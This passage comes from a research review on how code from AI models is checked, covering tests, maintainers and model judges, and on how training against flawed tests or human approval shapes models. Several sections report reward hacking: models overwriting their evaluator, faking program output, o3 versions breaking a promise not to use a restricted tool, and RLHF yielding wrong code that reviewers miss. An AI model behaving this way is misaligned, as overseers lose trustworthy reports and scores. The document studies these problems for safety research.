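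These results suggest that tests are an incomplete standard. Some patches passed the hidden tests without solving the problem or while breaking something else, and others worked but were not fit to merge. The gap was similar under a more lenient criterion, which accepted any patch that a maintainer rated at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this criterion, but the models still scored about half as well as they did on the tests.

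The study also shows that review is noisy. All 47 human patches had previously been merged, yet the maintainers rejected about 15 of them. Some projects' standards may have risen since, but a single rejection is still weak evidence that a patch is bad. The gap also varied by project, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. With only one or two reviewers per project, nobody can tell whether the projects or the reviewers caused this variation.

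Dividing by 0.68 corrects for this noise only roughly. It accounts for good patches that maintainers reject, but not for bad ones they accept. The study didn't measure how many bad patches maintainers accepted, though Wen and colleagues measured that kind of human error in their training experiment. The 68% is based on 47 patches, so it has a standard error of about 7 points, which the study's margins of error don't include.

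Unlike in ordinary review, the maintainers had no automated tests or style checks to run, and only knew that the patches had passed a grader based on tests. Agents had one attempt and could not respond to comments, whereas human contributors usually revise their work. The gap therefore applies to first drafts by models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models, or the same ones with a chance to revise, might do considerably better.

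The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid ones for only one issue. Three differences may explain why this share is so much lower than the 55% of SWE-Gym tasks whose tests could reject a correct fix. People had already screened SWE-bench Verified for unfair tests, and the researchers had not chosen the 31 patches at random. Zhang and colleagues also counted every task on which a test *could* reject a correct patch, even if it had never rejected a real one.

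*Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026) also compares test results with a maintainer's judgement. An active developer of LLVM, a widely used compiler toolkit, reviewed every test-passing patch from two agents. Some were invalid even though they changed the right part of the code. The share of valid patches was generally lower for miscompilations, in which the compiler silently produces a wrong program, than for crashes. This is expected when tests check for symptoms, because it is easy to confirm that a particular crash has stopped, but a silent error may remain for inputs that nobody tried.

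### Model judges

*The Counterfeit Conundrum* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could recognise subtly wrong code. The test set combined incorrect, model-written programs that had passed a weak check with an equal number of correct programs. CodeLlama 34B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and GPT-3.5 classified only about 60% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and tended to call wrong programs correct. GPT-4 classified about 80% correctly and did not show that bias.

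Some later judges make the opposite error. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models correct and faulty solutions to more than 700 short programming tasks. They asked for a verdict alone, for a verdict with an explanation, or for a verdict with an explanation and a corrected program. These are the error rates on the HumanEval tasks for the shortest and longest prompts:

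| Judge | False positives, verdict only | False positives, with explanation and fix | False negatives, verdict only | False negatives, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4% | 0.0% | 26.2% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.4% | 0.6% | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5% | 5.5% | 25.6% | 34.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 6.7% | 4.9% | 35.9% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1% | 6.1% | 57.3% | 84.1% |

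With the longer prompt, every judge accepted less faulty code but rejected more correct code. Of the judges' reasons for rejecting correct programs, 48.2% cited a logic error that wasn't there, and 14.1% cited a requirement that didn't exist. The false positive rates are low partly because many of the faulty programs were correct ones with a bug added deliberately, and such bugs may be easier to spot than a model's own mistakes.

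These results seem to contradict Ugare and Chandra, whose template made a judge more accurate by requiring more explanation. The difference may come from when and why the judge explains. Their template makes the judge trace the code before reaching a verdict. Jin and Chen's longest prompt has the judge give its verdict first, then explain it and propose a fix only if the verdict is no, which may encourage the judge to find fault. The models also differed, so this possible reason for the conflict remains untested.

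A judge's verdict on the same code can also change with the prompt. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked judges to choose the better of two answers and varied only the surrounding prompt, adding cues such as distracting text or an appeal to authority. Cues raised accuracy when they favoured the right answer and lowered it when they favoured the wrong one. When a GPT-based judge compared sets of unit tests, distracting text reduced its accuracy from 77.46% to 62.51%. Zhao and colleagues also describe work by Moon and colleagues in which redundant code swayed judges even though it didn't change the program's behaviour.

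For patches to whole repositories, what the judge sees strongly affects the balance between accepting wrong code and rejecting right code. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied 154 attempts by GPT-5.4, of which the official tests rejected 101. In 76 of these, the agent had left out something necessary. One patch was supposed to make Django reject any value other than true or false in a certain kind of search. It used the check `self.rhs not in (True, False)`, which looks right, but Python treats the number 1 as equal to `True`, so the patch still accepted 1.

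Given only the diff, GPT-4.1 caught 27% of such omissions and rejected almost no acceptable patches. Guo and colleagues then gave it a list of the requirements and possible missing work, without running code to check any of the items. With this list, on a small set of 32 attempts, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of the faulty patches but also rejected 86% of the acceptable ones, so it rejected more patches overall without getting much better at telling good from bad.

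Showing judges the official test results lowered both error rates for five of six models. Two of them classified all 122 remaining attempts correctly. But the same tests had determined the right answers, so this result shows only that a judge can use a reliable check when it has one. When Guo and colleagues replaced the official tests with generated tests and automatic code checks, their system caught 76% of the faulty patches but also rejected 66% of the acceptable ones.

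A judge's error rate also depends on which agent wrote the code. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, had three models judge patches from 35 versions of a coding agent on 250 SWE-bench Verified issues. The judges saw only the issue and the patch. Among failed patches for the same task, they accepted more of those from the stronger agents. A follow-up with eight versions of another agent found the same pattern, with an average rank correlation of 0.94 between an agent's ability and the judges' false positive rate.

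Unfair tests may explain some of this, since a strong agent's failed patch is more likely to be correct but wrongly rejected. Li notes that independent human review of the patches is still to come. If the pattern holds up, a false positive rate measured on today's model will underestimate the rate for a better one.

### Overlapping errors

Tests and judges can both accept wrong code when it violates a requirement nobody thought of, such as keeping two customers' invoices separate. Both can also reject correct code when the task is vague, though often for different reasons. A test may check for a detail copied from the reference patch, while a judge may apply a requirement it made up.

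Other errors affect only one of the signals. A missing library can make a correct patch fail a test but doesn't affect a reader's judgement. A program that stores answers to the 16 tested queries in a table passes the tests, but a reader who looks at the table should notice at once. Distracting text can mislead a judge but doesn't change a test result, and running a correct program can disprove a judge's claim that its logic is wrong.

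An exploratory part of *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* gives evidence on how much the errors of judges and tests overlap. Every program in it had passed a weak test suite, and judges had to separate the correct programs from those that stronger tests had shown to be wrong. On programs by models with about a billion parameters, GPT-5.6 had an AUC of about 0.96 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5. These judges would catch many of the small models' errors that the weak tests had missed.

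The judges did much worse on programs by frontier models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro each judged their own programs and each other's, with AUCs between 0.59 and 0.64. There was no clear difference between the two cases, so the low scores seem to arise because the programs are hard to judge, rather than because a model rates its own programs too highly. These results cover only two frontier models and short Python exercises. Most of the wrong programs also came from tasks with no correct program to compare, so the judges may partly have been recognising tasks with weak tests. Still, if the result holds for larger programs, adding a judge to the tests will help less as code models improve.

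None of these studies measures how often tests and a judge accept the same wrong patch, which matters when combining the two signals. Suppose the tests accept 25% of wrong patches and the judge accepts 30%. If their errors are independent, 7.5% of wrong patches pass both. If the judge accepts every wrong patch that passes the tests, 25% pass both, so adding the judge to the tests catches no additional wrong patches.

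To measure the overlap, researchers would need a random sample of patches, including some that fail the tests, each judged by the tests, a judge and a maintainer. They would also need a better standard of correctness than any of the three, such as unhurried expert review combined with a load test. Li and Guo and colleagues use test results as the standard, which hides the tests' mistakes. Rajan, Zhang and colleagues, and the TestJack audit compare patches with a reference, which hides any fault the reference shares. If the reference version of the invoice cache never cleared old entries, a patch with the same memory leak would match it on every input.

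## What training does with the errors in a test suite

The error rates in the previous section describe finished patches. In training, each test result also changes the model, so a test suite that accepts wrong code might train the model to write more of it. The harm depends partly on how often the tests are wrong, but more on whether their errors are random or always favour the same programs.

### Random errors

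Suppose a test suite passes a share t of the correct attempts (the true positive rate) and a share f of the wrong ones (the false positive rate). The difference, J = t − f, measures how well the suite distinguishes correct attempts from wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect suite, 0 for one that passes correct and wrong attempts equally often, and negative for one that passes wrong attempts more often.

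If a share p of the attempts is correct, the average score is pt + (1 − p)f. Subtracting this average from the expected score of each kind of attempt gives its expected advantage:

- Correct attempts: t − [pt + (1 − p)f] = (1 − p)J
- Wrong attempts: f − [pt + (1 − p)f] = −pJ

When J is positive, training therefore makes correct attempts more likely and wrong ones less likely on average. When J is negative, it does the reverse.

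Suppose 40 of 100 attempts are correct, and the tests pass 90% of correct attempts and 30% of wrong ones, so J is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The tests pass 36 correct attempts and 18 wrong ones, for an average score of 0.54. Correct attempts have an expected advantage of 0.9 − 0.54 = +0.36, and wrong ones 0.3 − 0.54 = −0.24. With perfect tests, these would be +0.6 and −0.4, so the errors shrink both advantages to 60% of their full size without changing their signs. As with the two invoice caches earlier, training favours a wrong attempt that passes as much as a correct one that passes. It discourages wrong attempts on average only because they pass less often.

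Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived this result in *Rate or Fate?* for the original form of GRPO, where dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of each update but not its direction. They predict that random errors affect how fast a model learns but not how good it eventually becomes. If J is 0.5, for example, training should take roughly twice as many steps.

To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,239 Python problems and randomly changed some of the test verdicts. They ran each condition five times and measured what share of 594 other problems the model solved on its first try. Before training, it solved about 12.8%.

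| J | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The sign of J determined the direction of learning, as predicted. The model lost nearly all its ability when J was slightly negative and hardly changed when J was 0. The prediction about final quality is still unsettled, because training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the models with noisy rewards were still behind.

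At the same J, accepting wrong code did more harm than rejecting correct code. The mix of programs that pass may explain this. At the start of training, if the tests accept 70% of wrong code, only about 17% of the passing programs are correct. If the tests instead reject 70% of correct code and accept no wrong code, few programs pass, but all that do are correct.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that a larger model, Qwen3 8B, tolerated a good deal of noise when trained on MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with three tests each. In their main experiment, they sometimes reversed every test result in a group of attempts. Scores of 0, 1, 0 and 0 would become 1, 0, 1 and 1, which changes the sign of every advantage. If this happens to 20% of groups, they cancel the contribution of another 20% on average, so the average gradient keeps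 its direction and 60% of its size.

Late in training, the model's average score on validation problems was 0.890 without noise. It stayed within one point of that at noise rates up to 20%, fell by about two points at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%. Later papers usually cite the result as tolerance of up to 15% noise. These estimates are rough: the true difference at 20% noise could plausibly range from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Some of the improvement also came from learning to present the code in the right format, and the penalty for formatting errors stayed accurate throughout.

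Reversing the results of individual attempts lowered the score more than reversing those of whole groups. At 10% noise, the best score was 0.864 with individual reversals and 0.891 with group reversals, compared with 0.900 without noise. Individual reversals can change which attempts in a group look best, whereas group reversals leave each group's ranking either unchanged or exactly reversed.

Tolerance of reward errors also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi describe a mathematics experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% after training with the rewards for 40% of questions reversed, close to its 75.9% without noise. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with 30% reversed, although J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

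### The same wrong program every time

In all these experiments, a given wrong program passed or failed at random. Real tests are more consistent. If the faulty invoice cache passes the one-customer tests once, it will pass them every time, so the error doesn't average out over training.

The earlier result changes when the test suite's errors always favour the same wrong program. Suppose the 18 wrong attempts that pass are all copies of the faulty cache, and the other 42 wrong attempts crash. J is still 0.6, and wrong attempts still have an average advantage of −0.24. But each faulty cache has an advantage of 1 − 0.54 = +0.46, while each crash has −0.54, so training makes the faulty cache more common. The faulty cache also has a higher advantage than the average correct attempt, which gets +0.36 because the tests reject a tenth of the correct ones.

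J also changes during training, so a good value at the start does not guarantee a good value later. Once the crashing programs have disappeared, every remaining wrong attempt passes, which raises the false positive rate to 100% and lowers J from 0.6 to −0.1. Even if the tests accepted all correct code, J would fall to 0, and training would not favor the sound cache.

Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that their random noise doesn't model persistent blind spots. They also tried a more realistic kind of error by replacing the test runner with a judge, a model that predicted whether each test would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. With the smaller judge, the trained model then got worse while the judge's scores for it kept rising. They ran each judge once, and the two differed in the number and kind of their errors.

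### Two models, two sets of tests

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports the most direct experiment on errors that a real test suite makes by itself. It compares two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct trained on the same 250 MBPP tasks, with the same settings, number of steps and groups of eight attempts, and repeats the comparison with five random seeds. Only the tests used to compute the reward differed. The "leaky" version used MBPP's original tests, about three per task, while the "hardened" version replaced them with about 105 automatically generated tests per task.

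Before training, the model wrote 16 solutions to each task. A task counted as leaky if any solution passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Of all the solutions that passed the original tests, 15.3% failed the extra ones.

During training, the leaky version earned 8.37 points more reward than the hardened version, but this did not reflect better programming. On 292 tasks that neither version had trained on, scored with extra tests of the same kind, the hardened version solved 0.20 points more. The 90% interval for this difference is −0.42 to +0.74 points, well within the 1.5-point loss set in advance in the plan as the largest that would count as harmless.

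The original tests clearly rewarded many incorrect programs. To check whether the extra tests were too strict and the leaky version had earned its additional reward fairly, the study examined all 2,821 attempts that the original tests had rewarded and the extra tests rejected. Of these, 47.57% had real bugs. The others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests, inputs that broke the task's rules, disagreements over conventions, or time limits. The share with real bugs fell from 68.84% as the human author approved more exceptions. Because many of the failures came from the same few tasks, the uncertainty is wide, from about 36% to 61%.

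Training did not make the model rely more on these errors. Attempts that failed the extra tests made up 14.5% of rewarded attempts in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. On the tasks where the mistakes persisted most, the untrained models had usually produced the same wrong outputs. On the task with the most mistakes, all 55 confirmed bugs came from different programs, so the model had not settled on one faulty solution.

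This steady share is consistent with the arithmetic, because the training signal does not distinguish between correct and wrong programs that both pass. Both can still become more common as failing programs disappear. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one pass, every passing attempt was a false positive, so training on those groups reinforced only wrong programs.

The experiment may have found little harm partly because training produced only small gains. Both versions improved by 2.3 to 2.9 points on unseen MBPP tasks and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests. The largest loss consistent with the data at the 95% level, 0.75 points, would be about a third of that improvement. Flawed tests could cause a much larger loss with a method that raises a model's score by 40 points.

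There was also weak evidence of harm on the kinds of task that the original tests check badly. On 47 unseen tasks that the early audit had marked as leaky, the hardened version finished 1.60 points ahead, compared with 0.03 points on 81 clean ones. But this analysis wasn't in the original plan, and five tasks accounted for most of the difference. With a second model, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, the difference was about 1.4 points in the opposite direction.

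The main findings about rewarded errors were more consistent. Real bugs made up 45% of the disputed rewards for DeepSeek-Coder and 63% for Llama 3.2 1B, though the Llama audit was less thorough. In new 800-step runs with both models, the share of groups in which only wrong programs passed did not grow. The evidence for this is good for DeepSeek-Coder but weaker for Llama, where the test would have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time.

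All three models have between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the main runs lasted 400 steps on short exercises. Larger models may be better at finding gaps in the tests, and whole repositories give them more places to look. The results show that flawed tests can inflate the training score without doing measurable damage at this scale, but they don't establish this for frontier models working on large projects.

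### Errors that a model can learn to use

Errors in a checker have done much more damage in arithmetic. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers. With an accurate checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. They then added different errors to the checker and tracked both the reward and the true accuracy.

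Random errors mostly slowed learning. Systematic false negatives had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid whatever the checker wrongly rejected. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer that a language detector classified as English. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3-7B filled its answers with repeated English words, which the detector failed to classify as English. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

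Systematic false positives were worse. When the checker accepted answers that were close to correct, the models soon learned to produce answers that it nearly always accepted, and their accuracy stopped improving. In other runs, the checker accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model usually began with it and then did the arithmetic properly, but its accuracy levelled off. When the word was "python", the model wrote what looked like a Python program and made up the output. According to Gupta and Joshi, that model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with an accurate checker.

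Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by how often the untrained model already produces the rewarded feature and by the feature's *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that answers with the feature would have under an accurate checker. Frequency matters because training can't reinforce a feature that never appears. A common feature with a negative conditional advantage leads to collapse, because answers with it tend to be worse than average. If a common feature's conditional advantage is positive, training usually plateaus, because the model can get the easy reward while still doing the task.

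The number of errors at the start was a poor guide to the outcome. One checker accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the correct result. Another accepted only those on one side, so it made fewer errors, but it did more harm because it consistently pushed the model's answers in that direction. Ranking the two checkers by J before training would have put them in the wrong order.

These results don't contradict the leaky-suite experiment. In the arithmetic task, a single word earned a reward on every question, so the model could use one shortcut everywhere. A weak test for sorting a list and a weak test for reading a date usually miss different errors, so learning to exploit one doesn't help with the other. If this explanation is right, the most dangerous flaws are those shared by many tasks, such as tests that never include a second customer or a bug in the program that runs all the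 tests.

There is also some direct evidence of harm in code. Egashira and colleagues cite Nvidia's 2025 *AceReason-Nemotron* work, in which adding verification errors to code training made the results worse, but they have not tested their own explanation on programming tasks.

### From honest errors to reward hacking

The wrong programs in the leaky-suite experiment looked like honest attempts, and a search found no signs that the models had tried to cheat. In deliberate reward hacking, by contrast, the model targets the scoring process itself, for example by changing the tests or detecting when it is being graded.

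When models have access to the scoring process, training can make this behaviour dominant. Gupta and Joshi describe two experiments in which a model could overwrite the program that evaluated it. In one, a version of Phi-4-mini ended up hacking the evaluation in 99.9% of attempts and solving only 1.2% of the problems. In the other, two of eight models trained only by reinforcement learning began to hack. The leaky-suite models had no comparable hack to learn, so their steady error rate is weak evidence about this risk.

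Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite a 2025 Anthropic study of reward hacking in production training, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, as evidence that the consequences can spread beyond the hacked tasks. Models trained on overt hacking also behaved worse on prompts unlike those in training. One remedy is *inoculation prompting*, in which the training instructions permit the shortcut, so that taking it no longer goes against the developer's wishes. This reduces bad behaviour on other prompts but doesn't always prevent it.

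An ordinary wrong program may not have this effect. A model whose code leaves out the second customer has made a mistake, but it hasn't learned that ignoring instructions is rewarded. No experiment has yet compared the two kinds of error directly, so this distinction is only a reasonable inference.

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied a broader tendency that they call *reward-seeking*. A reward-seeking model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, even when users or developers want something else. It does not necessarily cheat, and if the grader rewards the right thing, it behaves exactly like a model that wants to do the task well. The researchers point out in a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), that a model can also hack tests out of habit, without thinking about graders.

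To tell the two apart, the researchers changed the model's beliefs by training two copies of it on different invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then wrote code in the style its supposed grader preferred, the model was reward-seeking. The researchers didn't state the preference in the prompt because a capable model might detect that it was being tested and respond to that instead.

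They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often than earlier ones, while their responses to other authorities changed much less. Højmark and colleagues give a striking example. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, but it needed the tool to finish a coding task. The researchers then measured how often it broke the promise:

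| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. Training gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, to hack rewards had a similar effect on coding style, raising the average gap from 33 to 86 points.

Reward-seeking could make the gaps in a test suite more harmful than the leaky-suite experiment found. A model that merely repeats its old mistakes passes weak tests by accident, whereas a reward-seeking model that recognises a weak test could stop working once it has done enough to pass. But Højmark and colleagues did not vary the quality of the tests in o3's training, so they can't show that flawed tests caused the reward-seeking. It might also have developed with very good tests, since trying to score well with the grader is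 rewarded there too.

### Stronger tests and what they cost

An obvious remedy is to write better tests, and sometimes this is easy. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) examines tests for AI agents that use simulated phone apps. In one set of tasks, the agent must ask coworkers to pay their share of a dinner. The tests checked that each person had received the right request but didn't count the requests, so an agent that sent a request twice still passed.

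Abrich added a check on the number of new records to this set of tasks and another to a second set with the same kind of fault. The new checks rejected all six runs with duplicates and accepted all six correct runs, as well as all 13 earlier agent runs that had passed the old tests. Training on the old tests would have given runs with duplicates the same full reward as correct runs, so it would have neither encouraged nor discouraged duplicates.

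Errors also tend to cluster in particular tasks, which makes them easier to remove. In the leaky-suite experiment, false positives made up 45.9% of rewarded attempts on tasks that the early audit had marked as leaky, and only 2.1% on the others. Repairing the tests for the worst 18 of the 250 tasks would remove about half of the false positives. A trainer can find most of these tasks before training by sampling some solutions and running them on stronger tests. The attempts that training produces anyway then provide a further check, which revealed 74 more leaky tasks in this experiment.

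Repairing a whole collection is much harder. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) wanted to train models to write fast programs. Weak tests are especially dangerous here because a program that skips part of the work is often faster than one that does it all, and a reward for speed would favour it unless it failed the tests.

Chambon and colleagues began with 12,275 problems from the CodeContests collection and reran the human solutions to check which were correct. For each problem, a language model wrote ten programs that generate test inputs, and each program supplied 15 candidate tests. The researchers kept a test only if the human solutions agreed on the answer. They added 430,215 tests to check correctness and 352,740 larger tests to measure speed.

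A new failure is often hard to interpret. Suppose the task is to find the largest difference between neighbouring numbers in a list, and a new test uses a list with only one number. A solution that everyone had considered correct now crashes. If the problem statement guarantees at least two numbers, the test is invalid. If it allows one, the solution was always wrong. If it doesn't specify a minimum length, the problem statement itself is unclear, and changing the tests can't fix it.

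Chambon and colleagues found all three cases, so they removed bad tests, corrected the labels of solutions, and dropped unsuitable problems. This left 2,723 of the 12,275 problems, or 22%. They chose to lose some usable problems so that the remaining ones would be more reliable. Their method also depends on the human solutions. If the people who wrote them all misunderstood a problem in the same way, their solutions will agree on a wrong answer, and the method will keep the test that requires it.

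Test quality clearly affected the speed of the trained model's code. Only 1,302 of the cleaned problems had tests that could reliably separate fast solutions from slow ones. When Chambon and colleagues trained on the other problems instead, the share of answers that were correct and among the fastest 30% fell by 43.5% in relative terms. The problems also differed, so the tests may not account for the whole drop. In the leaky-suite experiment, by contrast, better tests hardly changed the result.

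The benchmark audits showed that stricter tests can also reject more correct code. Suppose new tests reduce the false positive rate from 30% to 10% but also reduce the true positive rate from 90% to 70%. J stays at 0.6, so the basic formula shows no benefit. The experiments suggest the change may still be worth making, because false negatives did less harm than false positives in both code and arithmetic. The exception is a task whose tests reject every correct answer, because the model then learns nothing from it.

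A trainer can save resources by using the best checker only occasionally. Egashira and colleagues alternated their flawed checker with an accurate one. Using the accurate checker once every ten steps was mostly enough to get past a plateau, but preventing collapse required it every second step. The models often kept the habit that the flawed checker rewarded and learned to combine it with correct work. For code, a trainer could try the same approach with expert review or a long load test, although neither would be perfectly accurate.

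### A test at larger scale

The leaky-suite comparison needs repeating with a much larger model, whole repositories and thousands of training steps. One version of the model would train on a project's original tests and another on carefully strengthened ones. A third would train on the strengthened tests with random errors added at the same rates as in the original tests. If the first version did worse than the third, the cause would be the persistence of the original tests' errors, since the error rates would be the same. No version should be able to alter its tests, so that deliberate hacking doesn't confuse the comparison.

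As in the experiments proposed earlier, the researchers would need separate tests for the final scores and expert review of some of the code. They should also count wrong programs that pass as a share of *all* attempts, because their share of passing attempts can stay level while the numbers of wrong and correct programs that pass both increase. The most informative result would come from projects the models had never seen. If the version trained on the original tests made the same kinds of mistake there more often than before training, it would have learned a bad habit that carries over to new projects. If the extra mistakes appeared only on its training tasks, the main effect of the flawed tests would have been to make its measured progress misleading. Repeating Højmark and colleagues' belief test at several points would show whether weak tests also make a model more inclined to try to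 satisfy the grader.

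## What a model learns when it is trained for approval

Reviewers, like test suites, tend to miss the same kinds of faults from one attempt to the next. A reviewer who never checks whose invoices a cache holds will approve every version that mixes them up. A model trained for approval can therefore raise its score either by writing better code or by writing code whose faults reviewers tend to miss. In the best-known experiment on which of these happens, Wen and colleagues had people judge the programs.

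### Ten students with ten minutes per program

Wen and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on people's ratings supplies the reward. They first trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to imitate reference solutions from APPS, a collection of algorithmic programming problems. They then applied reinforcement learning on 2,165 problems. APPS problems have 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

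The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how people check programs. In a pilot study, people checking a program wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests and avoided awkward inputs such as very large numbers. The researchers therefore gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest APPS tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. They defined the simplest tests as those that the most programs passed before reinforcement learning.

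Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, then judged programs from before and after this training. They had ten minutes per program, could write and run their own tests, and didn't know which version of the model had written it. They stated how confident they were that each program was correct, and any figure above 50% counted as approval. A fully confident verdict paid $9 if it was right and $1 if it was wrong.

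Across 250 problems, approval rose by 14.3 points, while correctness barely changed. The students also made more mistakes:

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs that students approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

The second row covers only problems that both versions got wrong, so a change in which problems the model could solve doesn't explain the rise. Less effort from the students doesn't explain it either, because they spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

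Students accepted wrong programs mainly because the programs passed the students' own tests. In the cases Wen and colleagues describe, wrong programs from the trained model passed all three to five tests that a student wrote, while wrong programs from the earlier version typically failed the first. The trained model's programs weren't always closer to being correct. In one pair, its program passed 32.6% of the APPS tests and the earlier version's passed 58.1%, but students found the fault only in the earlier version's program.

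The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that students looked for first. In one problem, a cinema clerk sells 25-rouble tickets to a queue of people holding notes of 25, 50 or 100 roubles, and the program must work out whether the clerk can always give change. The program written before training looked back one and two places in the queue without checking that those places existed, a mistake that students easily spotted. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it did not make this mistake, and it passed all five tests that a student wrote for it.

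The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. Students who couldn't follow the logic relied on their own small tests, which were similar to the tests used in training.

### Approval or thin tests

The reward in this experiment was execution feedback, although the experiment is usually cited as evidence about human approval. Nobody read the programs during the reinforcement learning, and no judge model scored them.

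Wen and colleagues defend the substitute by showing that this two-test reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the students' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between different people's verdicts. The full APPS tests had a correlation of only 0.49, so passing two easy tests predicted approval better than being correct did. But signals that agree closely on one set of programs can still have different effects in training, as SWE-RM's two early judges did.

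The experiment is therefore at least as much about incomplete tests as about approval. Wen and colleagues also trained the model on each problem's full set of tests and had students judge programs for 160 of the 250 problems. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with two tests. The students also became more confident and better calibrated. Since reinforcement learning on a more complete reward misled people much less, the results suggest that gaps in the reward were the main reason people were misled.

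The leaky-suite experiment in the previous section found no measurable harm from training on about three tests per task. Wen and colleagues used harder problems, and their reward was weaker because they chose the two tests that the model already passed most often, which give little information about whether a program works. The leaky-suite experiment also had no human evaluators, so it couldn't show whether the remaining errors had become harder for people to notice.

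After training, people can approve a larger share of wrong programs because fewer of the errors are easy to catch, even if the model has learned nothing about persuading them. Suppose students approve 60% of wrong programs that pass simple tests and 10% of those that fail them. If 40% of wrong programs pass simple tests, students approve 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 30% of all wrong programs. If training raises that 40% to 76%, they approve 0.76 × 0.6 + 0.24 × 0.1 = 48%. These invented figures nearly reproduce the measured rise from 29.6% to 47.9%, although neither kind of wrong program has become more convincing.

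This is still a problem for anyone who relies on review, because the remaining errors are the ones that review misses. But it can happen without the model intending to deceive. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. The detector had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger, but it did little better than chance on theirs. That would be expected if their model was making ordinary mistakes, though a detector can also fail for other reasons.

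The drop in readability is a different problem from the feared one, which is tidy changes that hide a production fault. The two-test reward didn't depend on how a program was written, so it didn't penalise tangled code. A maintainer would often reject such code, and in the March 2026 maintainer study, poor quality was one of the main reasons maintainers rejected patches that passed the tests. Training on merge decisions should therefore favour short, conventional changes like the invoice cache. The experiment can't show whether it would also make wrong changes of this kind more common.

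The statistical evidence is modest as well. The error rate rose for nine of the ten students, and a test on the size of the increase gave p = 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If each student were equally likely to get better or worse, a split at least as uneven as nine to one would occur about 2% of the time, so the direction is more certain than the size. Neither figure accounts for variation between training runs. The model is also small and nearly three years old, and current models make fewer and different mistakes.

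Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found serious problems in the study's code. They focused on the study's other half, in which a model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. The code cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, more than 86% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model didn't receive the story at all. When they restored the stories and used a newer model that reasoned before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. The reward hacking disappeared and did not return when they cut the stories again, which suggests the original result was fragile.

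In the programming half of the study, Chandna and colleagues found that Wen and colleagues' code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. The token limit could have encouraged dense code, which would be another explanation for the drop in readability. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the programming training or any of the human evaluations, so their work neither confirms nor overturns the programming result. Wen and colleagues told them that the flaws in the reward were part of the design, because real evaluators also have limited information. Chandna and colleagues accept that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in production systems trained on user feedback. They doubt that the study measures how strong the effect is when the feedback comes from paid annotators.

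### Judges without a reference answer

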